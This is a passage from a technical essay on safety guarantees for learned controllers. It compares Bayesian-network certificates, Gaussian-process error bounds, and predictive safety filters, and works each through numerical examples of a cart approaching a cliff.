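| Zigzag, car | Learned | 1.00 | 0.786 | 0.214 |
| Zigzag, car | Certified | 1.00 | 0.855 | 0.145 |
| Open field, hovercraft | Learned | 1.00 | 0.668 | 0.332 |
| Open field, hovercraft | Certified | 1.00 | 0.971 | 0.029 |

The learned policy for the puck was both unsafe and hard to certify. Its bound is 0.556 below 1. Failures under the model account for 0.262 of that gap, and looseness in the bound accounts for the other 0.294. Optimising the bound reduced both. The learned policies for the car and the hovercraft never failed in simulation, so nearly all of their gap is looseness. Optimising the bound made these policies easier to certify but did not visibly improve their safety under the model.

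A hundred successful simulated runs rule out a failure rate above 3% at 95% confidence, which is about the same as the certified hovercraft's bound of 0.971. The engineer could simulate a million runs on such a small network within minutes, and these would reveal much rarer failures. But if the cart fails only when it starts within a millimetre of some position, a million runs from other positions will not show it, whereas a valid bound covers every state in the cell. The certificate is therefore most valuable when the starting state varies and nobody knows which states are dangerous.

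A poorly trained dynamics model can also cause a low bound. Wicker and colleagues trained a BNN for v1 by variational inference. The model's ten-step predictions were far from the true trajectory after 10 passes through the data, still clearly off after 50, and close after 250 and 1,500. Both the certified policy and its bounds improved as the model did. An engineer should therefore check that the model has finished training before attributing a low bound to the policy or the proof.

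### The cost of the grid

The method has to compute a bound for every cell at every time step. If each of $n$ state variables is divided into $m$ intervals and the horizon is $N$ steps, that makes

$$N m^n$$

evaluations. With ten intervals per variable and 50 steps, a system with four state variables needs 500,000 evaluations. One with twelve needs 50 trillion, which is 100 million times as many.

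Using 90 processor cores, Wicker and colleagues took about 6 hours to certify a policy for the puck and about 8 hours to find the certified policy. With 100 million times as many evaluations, the 6 hours would become about 68,000 years, even if each evaluation took no longer. A coarser grid takes less computation but gives worse bounds, because each bound has to hold for every state in a larger cell. Halving the width of the cells multiplies the computation by 16 for four state variables and by 4,096 for twelve.

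Searching for the best action multiplies the number of evaluations by $t^c$, giving $t^c N m^n$, where $c$ is the number of action variables and $t$ is the number of intervals each is divided into. For the puck's 100 actions, the search needs 100 times as many evaluations as certification alone, but the measured time rose by only a third. The paper does not explain the difference, so the formula is a better guide to how the amount of computation grows than to the running time of a particular program.

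Training the BNN and the learned policy took about 10 minutes, so certification was by far the slowest step. Computing a new certificate after each of the 15 rounds of data collection in v1 would take almost four days in total.

Wicker and colleagues tested larger systems by extending the puck task to more dimensions and shortening the horizon to a single step. They moved the goal along with the puck, so the method had to check only the cells the puck could reach next. The bound fell quickly as dimensions were added, but was still about 0.5 at 48 dimensions. They also certified networks with up to 1,000 hidden units in a 12-dimensional version of the task. These results show that interval arithmetic can work on larger networks for one step. The results do not extend to long trajectories, because ten successive steps with a guarantee of 0.5 each would give an overall guarantee of only about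 0.001.

### Deeper networks

Wicker and colleagues measured how much extra layers loosen the bound, using networks with 12 units per layer on half of the v1 state space. They kept the other settings equal, and training losses were similar. The average bound was 0.811 with one hidden layer, 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three.

They then certified the three-layer network again with more samples from the posterior, which took only 1.5 times as long. Its average bound rose to 0.867, and many cells that had previously had a bound of zero now had one above 0.6. The earlier bound was therefore low largely because they had used too few samples. Depth may still lower the bound, though, because the one-layer network's bound might also have risen with more samples.

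All these networks are small. With six inputs and four outputs, the three-layer network has 448 weights, fewer than the 554 in the single-layer network used in the main experiments.

### Tighter bounds for single predictions

Newer methods for verifying BNNs could improve the calculation for each cell. The original algorithm gives all its weight boxes the same fixed size. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) presents two algorithms that let each box grow. The first widens a box step by step until the proof fails, then keeps the last box for which it succeeded. The second also uses the network's gradient to extend the box further in directions that do not move the output toward the unsafe region.

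When a network has many weights, slightly widening a box around their posterior mean can greatly increase the posterior probability it contains. For 554 independent Gaussian weights, extending the box from 3 to 3.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean raises that probability from 22% to 77%.

Batten and colleagues prove that their bounds are tighter than those of the original sampling method and report improvements of up to 40% on standard image benchmarks. Their method verifies single predictions of a BNN, as the recursion must do for each cell. Even a modest improvement per step would compound over a long trajectory. Over 50 steps, a guarantee of 0.95 per step multiplies to 0.08, and one of 0.97 to 0.22. But the larger boxes help only when the posterior is continuous, such as the Gaussian of variational inference. They would change little in the main puck experiments, which use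 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and so need no boxes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, replace the proof with a statistical guarantee. They sample inputs and networks, compute the outputs, and draw the smallest region of a chosen shape that contains them all. For outputs with $n$ components and a region bounded by $L$ flat sides, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the outputs lies outside the region, with confidence $1 - \beta$, if the number of samples is at least

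$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + n + L\right).$$

For the puck's four state variables and a box with eight sides, about 2,400 samples are enough for a 1% error at 95% confidence.

This method accepts a BNN for one step, but it does not fit directly into the recursion because it bounds an average over inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, while the recursion requires a bound for the worst state in the cell. Zhang and colleagues bound the average over, say, the worst 5% of outputs rather than all outputs. Applying such a measure to the success rates of the sampled networks could reveal a policy that works on 95% of the plausible tracks and always fails on the rest.

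### Better finite models and barrier functions

Other researchers improve the finite model that stands in for the continuous system. A common choice is an interval Markov decision process, which uses lower and upper limits on the probability of moving from one cell to another, but this can lose information. Suppose the cart stops near the border between two goal cells with probability 0.5, and otherwise near the border between two cells short of the goal. If the side of the border is unknown in both cases, each of the four cells gets a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 0.5. These limits also allow the cart to stop short of the goal every time, so the certified probability of reaching it in this step is 0, although the true probability is 0.5.

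In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) instead record the probability of moving to a group of cells and assume the system lands in the worst cell in that group. In the example, the probability of moving to the group of two goal cells is 0.5, so the certified probability is also 0.5. They prove that this gives tighter guarantees than interval models for the same division of the states and the noise. The method also avoids the linear programming that some alternatives require.

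Their framework applies to systems with a known equation and noise from a given distribution. A BNN fits this description if we treat its weights as part of the noise, because the reach-avoid probability assumes that new weights are drawn at every step. The benefit would probably be small, because the method of Wicker and colleagues already tracks which group of cells each set of weights leads to, and would also find the 0.5 in the example. Both approaches divide the state space into cells, so the computation still grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

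A barrier function avoids the grid. The engineer looks for a function $B(x)$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and has an expected value that rises by at most $c$ per step from any safe state. The probability of entering an unsafe state within $N$ steps is then at most

$$B(x_0) + cN.$$

If $B(x_0)$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.001, the risk over 50 steps is at most 6%. For a BNN, the expected value is an average over the posterior, so she would still have to bound an integral over all the weights and show that the result holds in every safe state. The bound also covers only avoiding danger, so a cart that never moves could satisfy it. Gracia and Lahijanian consider barrier methods more conservative than finite models, so avoiding the grid may weaken the guarantee.

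### Following one set forward

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) avoid the grid by computing only what can happen from the current state. They start with a small set of possible states and calculate, step by step, a larger set that is certain to contain every state the system could reach. They describe each set with a linear function plus an error interval, which preserves many of the dependencies that interval arithmetic loses. For 72 state variables, the matrix in the linear function has 5,256 entries, whereas a grid with ten intervals per variable would have $10^{72}$ cells.

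The calculation runs on graphics processors. It is also differentiable, so training can penalise networks whose reachable sets are large, and a planner can adjust its actions to keep the sets small. Shen and Chou tested the method on a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, including trials on hardware. They also tested it on systems with up to 72 dimensions. They report that it is fast enough to replan while the robot is moving.

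This is the largest advance in scale among these methods, but it gives a different kind of guarantee. The dynamics model is a neural network with fixed weights, and the uncertainty has fixed bounds instead of a probability distribution. An engineer could run the calculation separately for each of 500 networks sampled from a posterior and count those under which the cart stays safe. This assumes that one network describes the track for the whole run, so the result would not be the reach-avoid probability that Wicker and colleagues certify. It would also cover only the chosen set of starting states, not the whole state space.

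### Infinite horizons for a Bayesian policy

All the bounds so far for BNN dynamics cover a limited number of steps and allow some probability of failure. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that such bounds are not enough for critical systems, since even a 99.9% guarantee permits many accidents if millions of vehicles rely on it. They certify that a system will never enter an unsafe state, however long it runs. But in their setting the BNN is the policy, and the dynamics are known and deterministic.

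A BNN with Gaussian weights can't meet this standard, because it always has some chance of drawing extreme weights that lead to a dangerous action. Lechner and colleagues therefore allow only weights within a chosen distance of their means. They then look for a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave under any of the allowed weights. For the cart, this might be all the positions and speeds from which it can still brake in time.

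A second neural network learns to recognise such a set, and a constraint solver checks the set. If the solver finds a counterexample, the network trains on it and the solver checks again. Once a set passes, the policy is safe forever as long as it rejects any weights outside the allowed range. Batten and colleagues note that the approach works only for small networks because it relies on mixed-integer programming.

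Rejecting weights makes sense for a policy, because the engineer decides how the controller behaves. If she also rejected weights from a BNN dynamics model, she could delete every network that predicts a slippery track. The model would then predict with certainty that the cart stops in time, but the friction of the real track would not change.

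## The view that a guarantee must hold for the real system

A certificate computed on a learned model protects the cart only if the model is accurate enough, and the model was too inaccurate on the wet rails. Many control engineers conclude that a safety proof must include a bound on the model's error. If an engineer knows that every prediction is within 10 centimetres of the real next position, she can treat the error as 10 centimetres of extra noise that always acts in the worst direction. A certificate computed with that noise applies to the real cart.

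Measurements alone can't provide such a bound, because a function can pass through every measured point and do anything in between. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, note that safe learning is in general impossible without assumptions. In a discontinuous system, for example, a slight change in the policy can drastically change the system's behaviour. So the guarantees in this line of work all start from assumptions about the real dynamics.

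### How abruptly the dynamics can change

The real dynamics are $f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u)$, where $h$ is a model taken from basic physics and $g$ is its unknown error. In the simplified cart example from earlier, the motor brings the cart back to 2 metres per second at the start of every step. The model $h$ predicts that the cart moves forward 1.52 metres in a step, and $g(x)$ is the extra distance that the real cart covers from position $x$.

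The simplest assumption is a known Lipschitz constant $L_g$, which limits how fast $g$ can change:

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L_g\,|x - x'|.$$

Suppose $L_g$ is 0.1 and an exact measurement at the 5-metre mark gives $g = 0$. Then $g$ is within 10 centimetres of zero at 6 metres and within 40 centimetres at 9 metres. The bound widens with distance from the data, as it should. But if a puddle has an edge 10 centimetres wide, and the cart slides 28 centimetres further on the wet side, $L_g$ must be at least 2.8. Each measurement then determines $g$ to within 10 centimetres only at positions less than 4 centimetres away, so the engineer would have to measure the track every 7 centimetres.

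Most of the theory uses a stronger assumption, that $g$ belongs to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space and has a bounded norm there. The space starts from a kernel $k(x, x')$, which one can picture as a bump centred on $x'$. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, describe its members as weighted sums of such bumps, $g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$. The norm measures how complicated the sum is:

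$$\|g\|_k^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j) \le B^2.$$

A function has a large norm if it is tall or if it changes over distances much shorter than the width of a bump. Two inequalities make this precise. For any $g$ with norm at most $B$,

$$|g(x)| \le B\sqrt{k(x,x)}, \qquad |g(x) - g(x')| \le B\sqrt{k(x,x) - 2k(x,x') + k(x',x')}.$$

For the cart, take the kernel $k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2\right)$ with $s = 10$ centimetres and $\ell = 1$ metre, and let $B = 3$. The first inequality keeps $g$ within 30 centimetres of zero everywhere, even before any measurements. The second limits its change to 3 centimetres over any 10 centimetres of track. A wet stretch that adds a single gradual bump, 28 centimetres at its peak, has norm 2.8 and satisfies the assumption. The sharp-edged puddle has norm at least 28 and violates it.

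### Noise and a safe place to start

The theory also holds only for certain kinds of noise. Koller and colleagues require sub-Gaussian measurement errors, meaning that large errors are no more likely than under a Gaussian of a given width. Any bounded error that averages zero qualifies. Two later papers, *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), assume that the system itself has independent Gaussian noise with the same known variance everywhere. A loose joint that stops the cart half the time would violate this assumption.

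Finally, the first run needs its own proof, which no data can yet support. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a policy that already brings the system back to its target from a small region around it. Koller and colleagues assume a backup controller that keeps the system inside a known safe region once it is there. ActSafe requires at least one policy that meets the cost budget on the real system, perhaps found in a simulator or learned from demonstrations. Vignola and colleagues require a policy that meets the budget with some margin under every model that their smoothness assumption allows. For the cart, a policy that stays on the left half of the track and moves at walking pace or slower might be enough.

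### Calibrated at every point and in every round

Given these assumptions, a Gaussian process (GP) with the same kernel can provide error bounds. After round $n$ of data collection it has a mean $\mu_n(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(z)$ for each state-action pair $z = (x, u)$. The model is all-time calibrated if there are numbers $\beta_n$ such that

$$\Pr\left[\,|f_j(z) - \mu_{n,j}(z)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(z) \;\text{ for all } n,\, z \text{ and } j\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

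where $j$ runs over the components of the state. Vignola and colleagues use the value

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{nT} + 1 + \ln\frac{d_x}{\delta}\right)}$$

for $d_x$ state variables and episodes of $T$ steps. The information gain $\gamma_{nT}$ is the most that $nT$ measurements could reveal about the function. It grows slowly for common kernels, although computing it exactly is intractable in general.

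With $B = 3$, $\delta = 0.05$, one state variable and an information gain of 5, $\beta_n$ is 7.2, whereas an ordinary 95% interval at a single point extends about 2 standard deviations each way. Where repeated runs have reduced $\sigma_n$ to 1 centimetre, the cart's error bound is therefore about 7 centimetres instead of 2.

The extra width is needed for the bound to hold at every point simultaneously. It has to, because the optimiser searches over policies and tends to pick those that benefit from the model's errors. If the bound held at each point only with 95% probability, the search could find the points where it fails.

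The guarantee has to hold in every round because the engineer looks at the data as they come in. If she recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after each of 100 measurements of the same quantity, the interval will miss the true value at least once in about 37% of such experiments. In safe exploration, the results also determine where the cart goes next. It drives closer to the cliff when earlier runs suggest good grip, but they may suggest this because of a chance error. A guarantee that held only for a dataset fixed in advance would not cover data collected this way.

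The probability $1-\delta$ is taken over the noise in the data, while the real dynamics are fixed. Vignola and colleagues stress that the real function need not be a random draw from the GP. The engineer must supply a bound $B$ but no prior distribution over tracks, which avoids part of Ben-Haim's objection to Bayesian remedies.

### From plausible models to a safe policy

Let $\mathcal{Q}_n$ be the set of all functions that stay within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the mean everywhere, and let $J^c(\pi, f)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $f$, as in LAMBDA. Suppose the learner runs only policies that meet the budget $d$ under every function in the set. If the model is calibrated, the real dynamics $f^*$ are in the set, so

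$$J^c(\pi_n, f^*) \;\le\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{Q}_n} J^c(\pi_n, f) \;\le\; d.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds in all rounds at once. It covers every policy before the search begins, so the optimiser's curse does not invalidate it, no matter how many policies the optimiser compared or why it chose this one.

The learner can also keep only the functions that have been plausible in every round so far, $\mathcal{M}_n = \mathcal{M}_{n-1} \cap \mathcal{Q}_n$. New data can then remove functions but never bring one back, so a policy that is safe under every function in the set stays safe under those that remain. As long as the assumptions hold, new data can't invalidate a certificate the way a second test run did in the five-network example.

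### Regions the system cannot leave

Berkenkamp and colleagues apply the idea to stability. They use a Lyapunov function $v(x)$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a bowl. If every step from a state in the region $v(x) \le c$ lowers $v(x)$, a system that starts in this region stays there and eventually settles at the target, so the region is called a region of attraction.

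The learner doesn't know the real next state, but it can bound $v$ there by adding the model's error to the prediction:

$$u_n(x) = v\big(\mu_{n-1}(x, \pi(x))\big) + L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(x, \pi(x)),$$

where $L_v$ is the Lipschitz constant of $v$. Checking that $u_n(x) < v(x)$ at infinitely many states is impossible, so the method checks a grid in which every state is within distance $\tau$ of a grid point. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes $v$ before the step by at most $L_v\tau$. It changes $v$ after the step by at most $L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1)\tau$, since both the dynamics and the policy respond to the move. The grid points therefore have to pass a stricter test:

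$$u_n(x) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau, \qquad L_{\Delta v} = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v.$$

Suppose the cart should stop at 8.5 metres, $v$ is its distance from that mark, and the policy aims to halve the distance every second. The model's error bound is 20 centimetres. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.3 for the dynamics and 0.5 for the policy, a grid with $\tau$ = 1 centimetre requires a margin of 3 centimetres. From 1 metre away, the cart will end up at most 70 centimetres from the mark. This is below 97 centimetres, the starting distance minus the margin, so the point passes. From 40 centimetres away, the cart could end up 40 centimetres from the mark, so the point fails, as do all points within 46 centimetres of the mark. If more data reduced the error bound to 2 centimetres, only points within 10 centimetres would fail, and there the guarantee would have to rely on the initial policy.

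The algorithm chooses the policy with the largest certified region, collects data inside it, and repeats. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the certified region lies inside the true region of attraction in every round. In their experiment, the method improved a neural network policy for a simulated inverted pendulum, which never fell over. An illustrative run reached the largest safe region after 30 measurements.

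The theorem covers only deterministic dynamics, so it wouldn't allow for the scatter from uneven rails. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it did for the BNN certificates. The ActSafe paper adds that the method needs a simulator that can be started from any state, which rules it out for ordinary learning on a running machine.

### Always keeping a way back

Koller and colleagues certify plans instead of a region. Before each action, their controller looks for a sequence of actions that satisfies all constraints and ends inside the safe region for any dynamics within the error bounds. It takes the first action only if it finds such a sequence. If it can't find a new one at the next step, it can follow the rest of the old one and then hand over to the backup controller. The cart may therefore leave the known stretch as long as it can still get back.

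To check a plan, the controller encloses the possible states at each step in an ellipsoid. It replaces $f$ with a linear approximation $\tilde f_\mu$ around the ellipsoid's centre $\bar z$ and bounds the error for any other point $z$ in it:

$$|f_j(z) - \tilde f_{\mu,j}(z)| \;\le\; \beta_n\sigma_{n,j}(\bar z) + \frac{L_{\nabla h,j}}{2}\|z - \bar z\|^2 + L_g\|z - \bar z\|.$$

The first term is the uncertainty about $g$ at the centre. The second accounts for the curvature of the physics model $h$, whose gradient has Lipschitz constant $L_{\nabla h,j}$. The third accounts for changes in $g$ across the ellipsoid. The next ellipsoid contains all states that are possible given these errors.

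With an error bound of 7 centimetres at the centre and an $L_g$ of 0.3, the cart's set of possible positions extends 7 centimetres each way after one second, 16 after two and 63 after five. Near the cliff, only short excursions would therefore pass the check.

The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system satisfies its constraints at every time step for as long as it runs. Koller and colleagues used the method to explore a simulated inverted pendulum safely. As and colleagues object that such controllers have no guarantee of finding a good policy and need a lot of computation to run in real time, because they solve an optimisation problem before each action.

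### Exploring to enlarge the safe set

ActSafe returns to the expected cost $J^c$ and begins with an expansion phase that ignores reward. Without this phase, a cautious learner may never discover that a better policy is also safe, because it collects data only from policies it already considers safe. During expansion, ActSafe runs the policy expected to visit the states with the largest $\sigma_n$, choosing only among policies it can prove safe. The data shrink the plausible set, so it can prove more policies safe. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward within the enlarged set of provably safe policies.

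ActSafe's main theorem has two parts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that ActSafe runs meets the cost budget on the real system. After enough episodes, it also finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one it could reach by safe expansion. The number of episodes sufficient to find this policy grows at least in proportion to $T^6/\epsilon^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps in a run. For thirty steps, $T^6$ is 729 million, so the theorem shows that learning will finish but gives no useful estimate of when. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on this number.

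In tests with GPs on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without violating the safety constraints. A version that planned with only the mean prediction violated them, as did OPAX, an exploration method that does not enforce constraints. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

### Replacing the worst case with samples

Nobody can search the whole plausible set for its worst member. Vignola and colleagues instead draw $M$ functions from the GP before learning starts and require the policy to be safe under each of them. The proof needs only one of the functions to be within a small distance $\zeta$ of the real dynamics everywhere. For this to happen with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough that

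$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\left(1 - e^{-d_x\left(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)}\right)}.$$

Here $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a function drawn from a zero-mean GP stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. After each round, the algorithm clips the samples to the current error bounds. If the model is calibrated, clipping can only move a sample closer to the truth.

The sample near the truth is still not the truth, so the algorithm reduces the budget from $d$ to $d - \Delta_\zeta$, where

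$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

In this formula, $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost per step and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the system's noise. Vignola and colleagues prove that any policy's cost under the real dynamics differs from its cost under the nearby sample by at most $\Delta_\zeta$. Every policy that passes therefore meets the original budget, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ over all episodes. One $\delta$ accounts for the chance that calibration fails, and the other for the chance that no sample is close enough.

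For the cart, these formulas require a very small $\zeta$ and a very large number of samples. This example assumes that the state is position and speed, the noise is 0.05 in each, the run is 30 steps long and a fall has a cost of 1. To use at most half of a budget of 0.01, $\zeta$ must be below 0.0002 mm. (A proof that used the fact that a fall ends the run could allow 0.006 mm.) Even for a much larger $\zeta$, at which $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is 5%, the cart would need about 10 million samples if $B = 3$ and about $5 \times 10^{18}$ if $B = 6$.

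Vignola and colleagues call the sample requirement a conservative worst case and use 30 samples in their GP experiments. For 30 to be enough at 95% confidence, each sample would need at least a 9.5% chance of being close to the truth. On the pendulum and cart-pole, their method nonetheless satisfied the constraints in every episode over five repetitions, while planning with the mean prediction violated them on both tasks.

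They also tested a version with neural networks on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. They first trained an ensemble of five networks on 25,000 transitions collected on the real car with a safe but suboptimal policy. During 75 further episodes, repeated three times, the car improved on that policy while its average collision cost stayed within the budget of 15 units of lost kinetic energy, which permits light contact with the tyres.

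The theorem, like ActSafe's, limits the expected cost, and Vignola and colleagues note that individual runs may exceed the budget. With a budget of 0.01 and a total failure probability of 5%, the cart's chance of falling in any one episode could be as high as 6%. To keep the expected number of falls over 100 episodes below 0.05, the engineer would have to set the budget at 0.0005, and the guarantee itself would still have a 5% chance of failing.

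### Finite models of the real system

Error bounds can also turn the cell-by-cell certificates for learned models into guarantees about the real system. The engineer can build an interval Markov decision process whose probability intervals account for both the model's error and the noise. These intervals then contain the real transition probabilities, so working backwards from the goal with the worst-case probabilities gives a lower bound on the real reach-avoid probability.

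When the simplified cart is in cell B, between 6.7 and 7.2 metres, the physics model predicts that it will land between 8.22 and 8.72 metres. With an error bound of 7 centimetres and noise of 5 centimetres, the probability of landing in the goal between 8 and 9 metres is at least 99.9% from anywhere in the cell. If the cart has no data there, the error bound is 30 centimetres, and the guaranteed probability falls to about 5%. This guarantee has to hold on the worst of the plausible tracks, whereas a BNN certificate averages over them.

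GPs with standard kernels work poorly when the state has many variables. Deep kernel learning passes the inputs through a neural network $\varphi$ and then applies the kernel to its outputs, $k(\varphi(z), \varphi(z'))$, so that the model can learn which differences between states matter. This makes better use of the data, but it makes the assumption behind the error bounds harder to justify. Suppose the network trains only on the dry half of the track, where position makes no difference, and learns a $\varphi$ that does not depend on position. The GP will then make the same prediction at the 9-metre mark as at the 4-metre mark, with the same small $\sigma_n$. The real dynamics vary with position, but no function in the new kernel space can, so the real dynamics lie outside that space whatever the value of $B$. Vignola and colleagues allow kernels of this form if $\varphi$ is bounded and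 Lipschitz, but they still require the real dynamics to belong to the space.

The engineer can also build the finite model directly from data and a Lipschitz bound, without a GP or a neural network. She starts the cart many times from the centre of a cell and records where it lands. If the cell extends 5 centimetres each way and the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1.3, the same disturbance would take the cart to within 6.5 centimetres of the recorded position from any other point in the cell. She counts a run as a success for the whole cell only if the cart lands at least 6.5 centimetres inside the target.

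If all 100 runs succeed, the probability of reaching the target from any state in the cell is at least 97%, at 95% confidence. But the 95% confidence has to hold for all cells and actions together. With 50 cells and 10 actions, this lowers the guaranteed probability to 91% per step, or about 40% over ten steps. A guarantee of 99% per step would need 917 successful runs for each pair of cell and action, or about 460,000 runs in total. Some of them would have to start right beside the cliff, so this method suits systems with a trusted simulator or a safe test site better than it suits a cart that has to learn while in use.

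### Theorems for GPs, experiments with ensembles

ActSafe's theorem applies to Gaussian processes, but its larger experiments use a policy with 750,000 parameters and an ensemble of networks that learn from camera images. This version departs from the theorem in several ways, and ActSafe describes it as a practical variant that applies the key ideas heuristically.

The plausible set consists of the ensemble's members, so the real dynamics would have to match one of the networks for a guarantee to hold. The algorithm adds a penalty for disagreement to the cost of each step, giving $c(x,u) + \lambda\|\sigma_n(x,u)\|$, instead of searching for the worst member. A large enough $\lambda$ would make this cost estimate pessimistic, but nobody knows how large, and As and colleagues tune it like any other setting. The agent has a warm-up period instead of a safe initial policy, and violations don't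 count during those 200,000 steps, about 4% of the total.

The GP experiments depart from the theory too. ActSafe simulates a number of trajectories, draws each next state from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_n$, and uses the highest cost among them. The largest of 30 such draws is on average about 2 standard deviations above the mean, but the theorem requires safety up to $\beta_n$ standard deviations, which was 7.2 in the cart example. Vignola and colleagues use the same shortcut in their main experiments and state that their theory does not cover it. When they compared it with the sampling method from their proof, neither produced a violation.

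The experiments are still good evidence that allowing for model error reduces accidents. On Safety Gym tasks, ActSafe had far fewer violations than LAMBDA after the warm-up and earned slightly less reward. In another test, the agent trained in one simulation and moved to a second with different motor strength and floor friction. Without its pessimism and its constraint-enforcing optimiser, it did not always make the transition safely. The experiments don't show that the theorem's probability of $1-\delta$ applies to an ensemble, and Vignola and colleagues write that their own ensemble version "does not inherit the GP theorems".

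The safety argument does not require a GP, however. Berkenkamp and colleagues accept any calibrated model, and As and colleagues suggest that recalibration could make a BNN qualify. The proof would then apply unchanged, but only once someone had shown that the BNN's error bounds hold at every point and in every round.

### Assumptions that data cannot confirm

Critics can fairly object that an engineer who doesn't know the dynamics can't know their norm or Lipschitz constant either. Data can show that a bound is too small. For example, if two exact measurements taken 10 centimetres apart differ by 5 centimetres, the cart's norm bound of 3 must be wrong, because it allows a difference of only 3 centimetres. But no finite set of measurements can show that a bound is large enough, because a sharper puddle may lie between any two of them. On this view, the theorem still depends on a guess, but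 the guess is about $B$ instead of the posterior.

Defenders can reply that the guess is at least explicit. A track inspector can dispute the claim that the sliding distance changes by no more than 3 centimetres over any 10 centimetres of track. A Gaussian prior over 554 network weights also implies something about puddles, but nobody can tell what by inspecting the prior. The engineer can also test how much the result depends on the guess by doubling $B$ from 3 to 6, which makes the cart's error bounds about 40% wider, and checking whether the policy still passes.

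This reply is convincing when physics supports the numbers, as it often does for friction, mass or motor strength. It is much weaker for a robot that learns from camera images, because nobody can say what a norm of 3 would mean there. An explicit assumption can also be badly wrong, in which case the theorem offers no protection.

One such assumption is that the real dynamics never change. If it rains after 50 dry runs over the same spot, the first wet run raises the average sliding distance only from 1.52 to 1.53 metres. A learner that keeps only the functions plausible in every round will still exclude those that the dry runs ruled out, including the one that is now correct.

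## The view that safety should be enforced action by action

The guarantees described so far cover a whole policy, and most of them no longer hold if the policy changes. Some engineers therefore don't try to prove the policy safe and instead check each action just before the machine carries it out. If a push would leave the cart unable to stop before the cliff, a safety filter replaces it with one that still lets the cart stop.

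Checking one action is easier than certifying a policy because the check starts from a known state. A drone with 12 state variables has too many states to cover with a grid, but a filter that plans nine steps ahead from the present state has to compute only four motor commands per step, or 36 numbers. The check also doesn't depend on where the action came from, so the filter keeps working when the policy changes.

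In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trace the idea of enforcing safety action by action to the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one. They prefer this approach to limiting expected cost. Early filters of this kind needed a hand-built model of everything relevant to safety, so they suited only known environments or simple rules. A filter that uses a learned model instead is only as reliable as the model's predictions.

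### How a predictive safety filter works

The controller of Koller and colleagues already looked for a way back before each action, but it also planned the task. A predictive safety filter leaves the task to the policy. At every time step, the following happens:

1. The policy proposes an action $a$.
2. The filter looks for a plan of $N$ actions, $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$. For each step of the plan it computes a reachable set $\mathcal{R}_n$, which should contain every state the system could be in by then.
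3. It rejects any plan whose reachable sets include an unsafe state or whose actions exceed the machine's limits.
4. It also rejects any plan whose last reachable set is not inside the terminal set $\mathbb{T}$, a region in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
5. Among the remaining plans, it picks the one whose first action is closest to $a$. The machine carries out only that action, and the procedure starts again.

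With $S$ for the safe states, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|a - u_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{R}_n \subseteq S \;\text{ for } n < N, \quad \mathcal{R}_N \subseteq \mathbb{T}.$$

If the policy's own action starts an acceptable plan, the minimum is zero and the filter changes nothing.

Suppose the cart is at 6 metres, moving at 2 metres per second, and a push can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second. The terminal set contains every position before the cliff where the cart stands still with its brake on. The policy's proposed action is full acceleration. After one second of this, the cart would be at 8.5 metres, moving at 3 metres per second, and even full braking would not stop it before the cliff. If it coasted for a second and then braked fully, the model predicts that it would stop exactly at the edge. With the error bounds from the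 example for Koller and colleagues' method, its possible positions after three seconds extend 28 centimetres each way, so the planned stopping point has to be 9.72 metres. The smallest correction is to slow down by 0.14 metres per second over the first second and brake hard for the next two.

Without the terminal set, a filter with a one-second horizon would accept a plan that ends at 9.5 metres at full speed. The terminal set also ensures that an acceptable plan exists at the next decision. After the cart takes the first action of an accepted plan, the rest of the plan still brings it to a standstill, even if the policy has changed completely in the meantime. This argument requires correct reachable sets and, as in the last section, a safe region to start from.

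### Telling noise from ignorance in an ensemble

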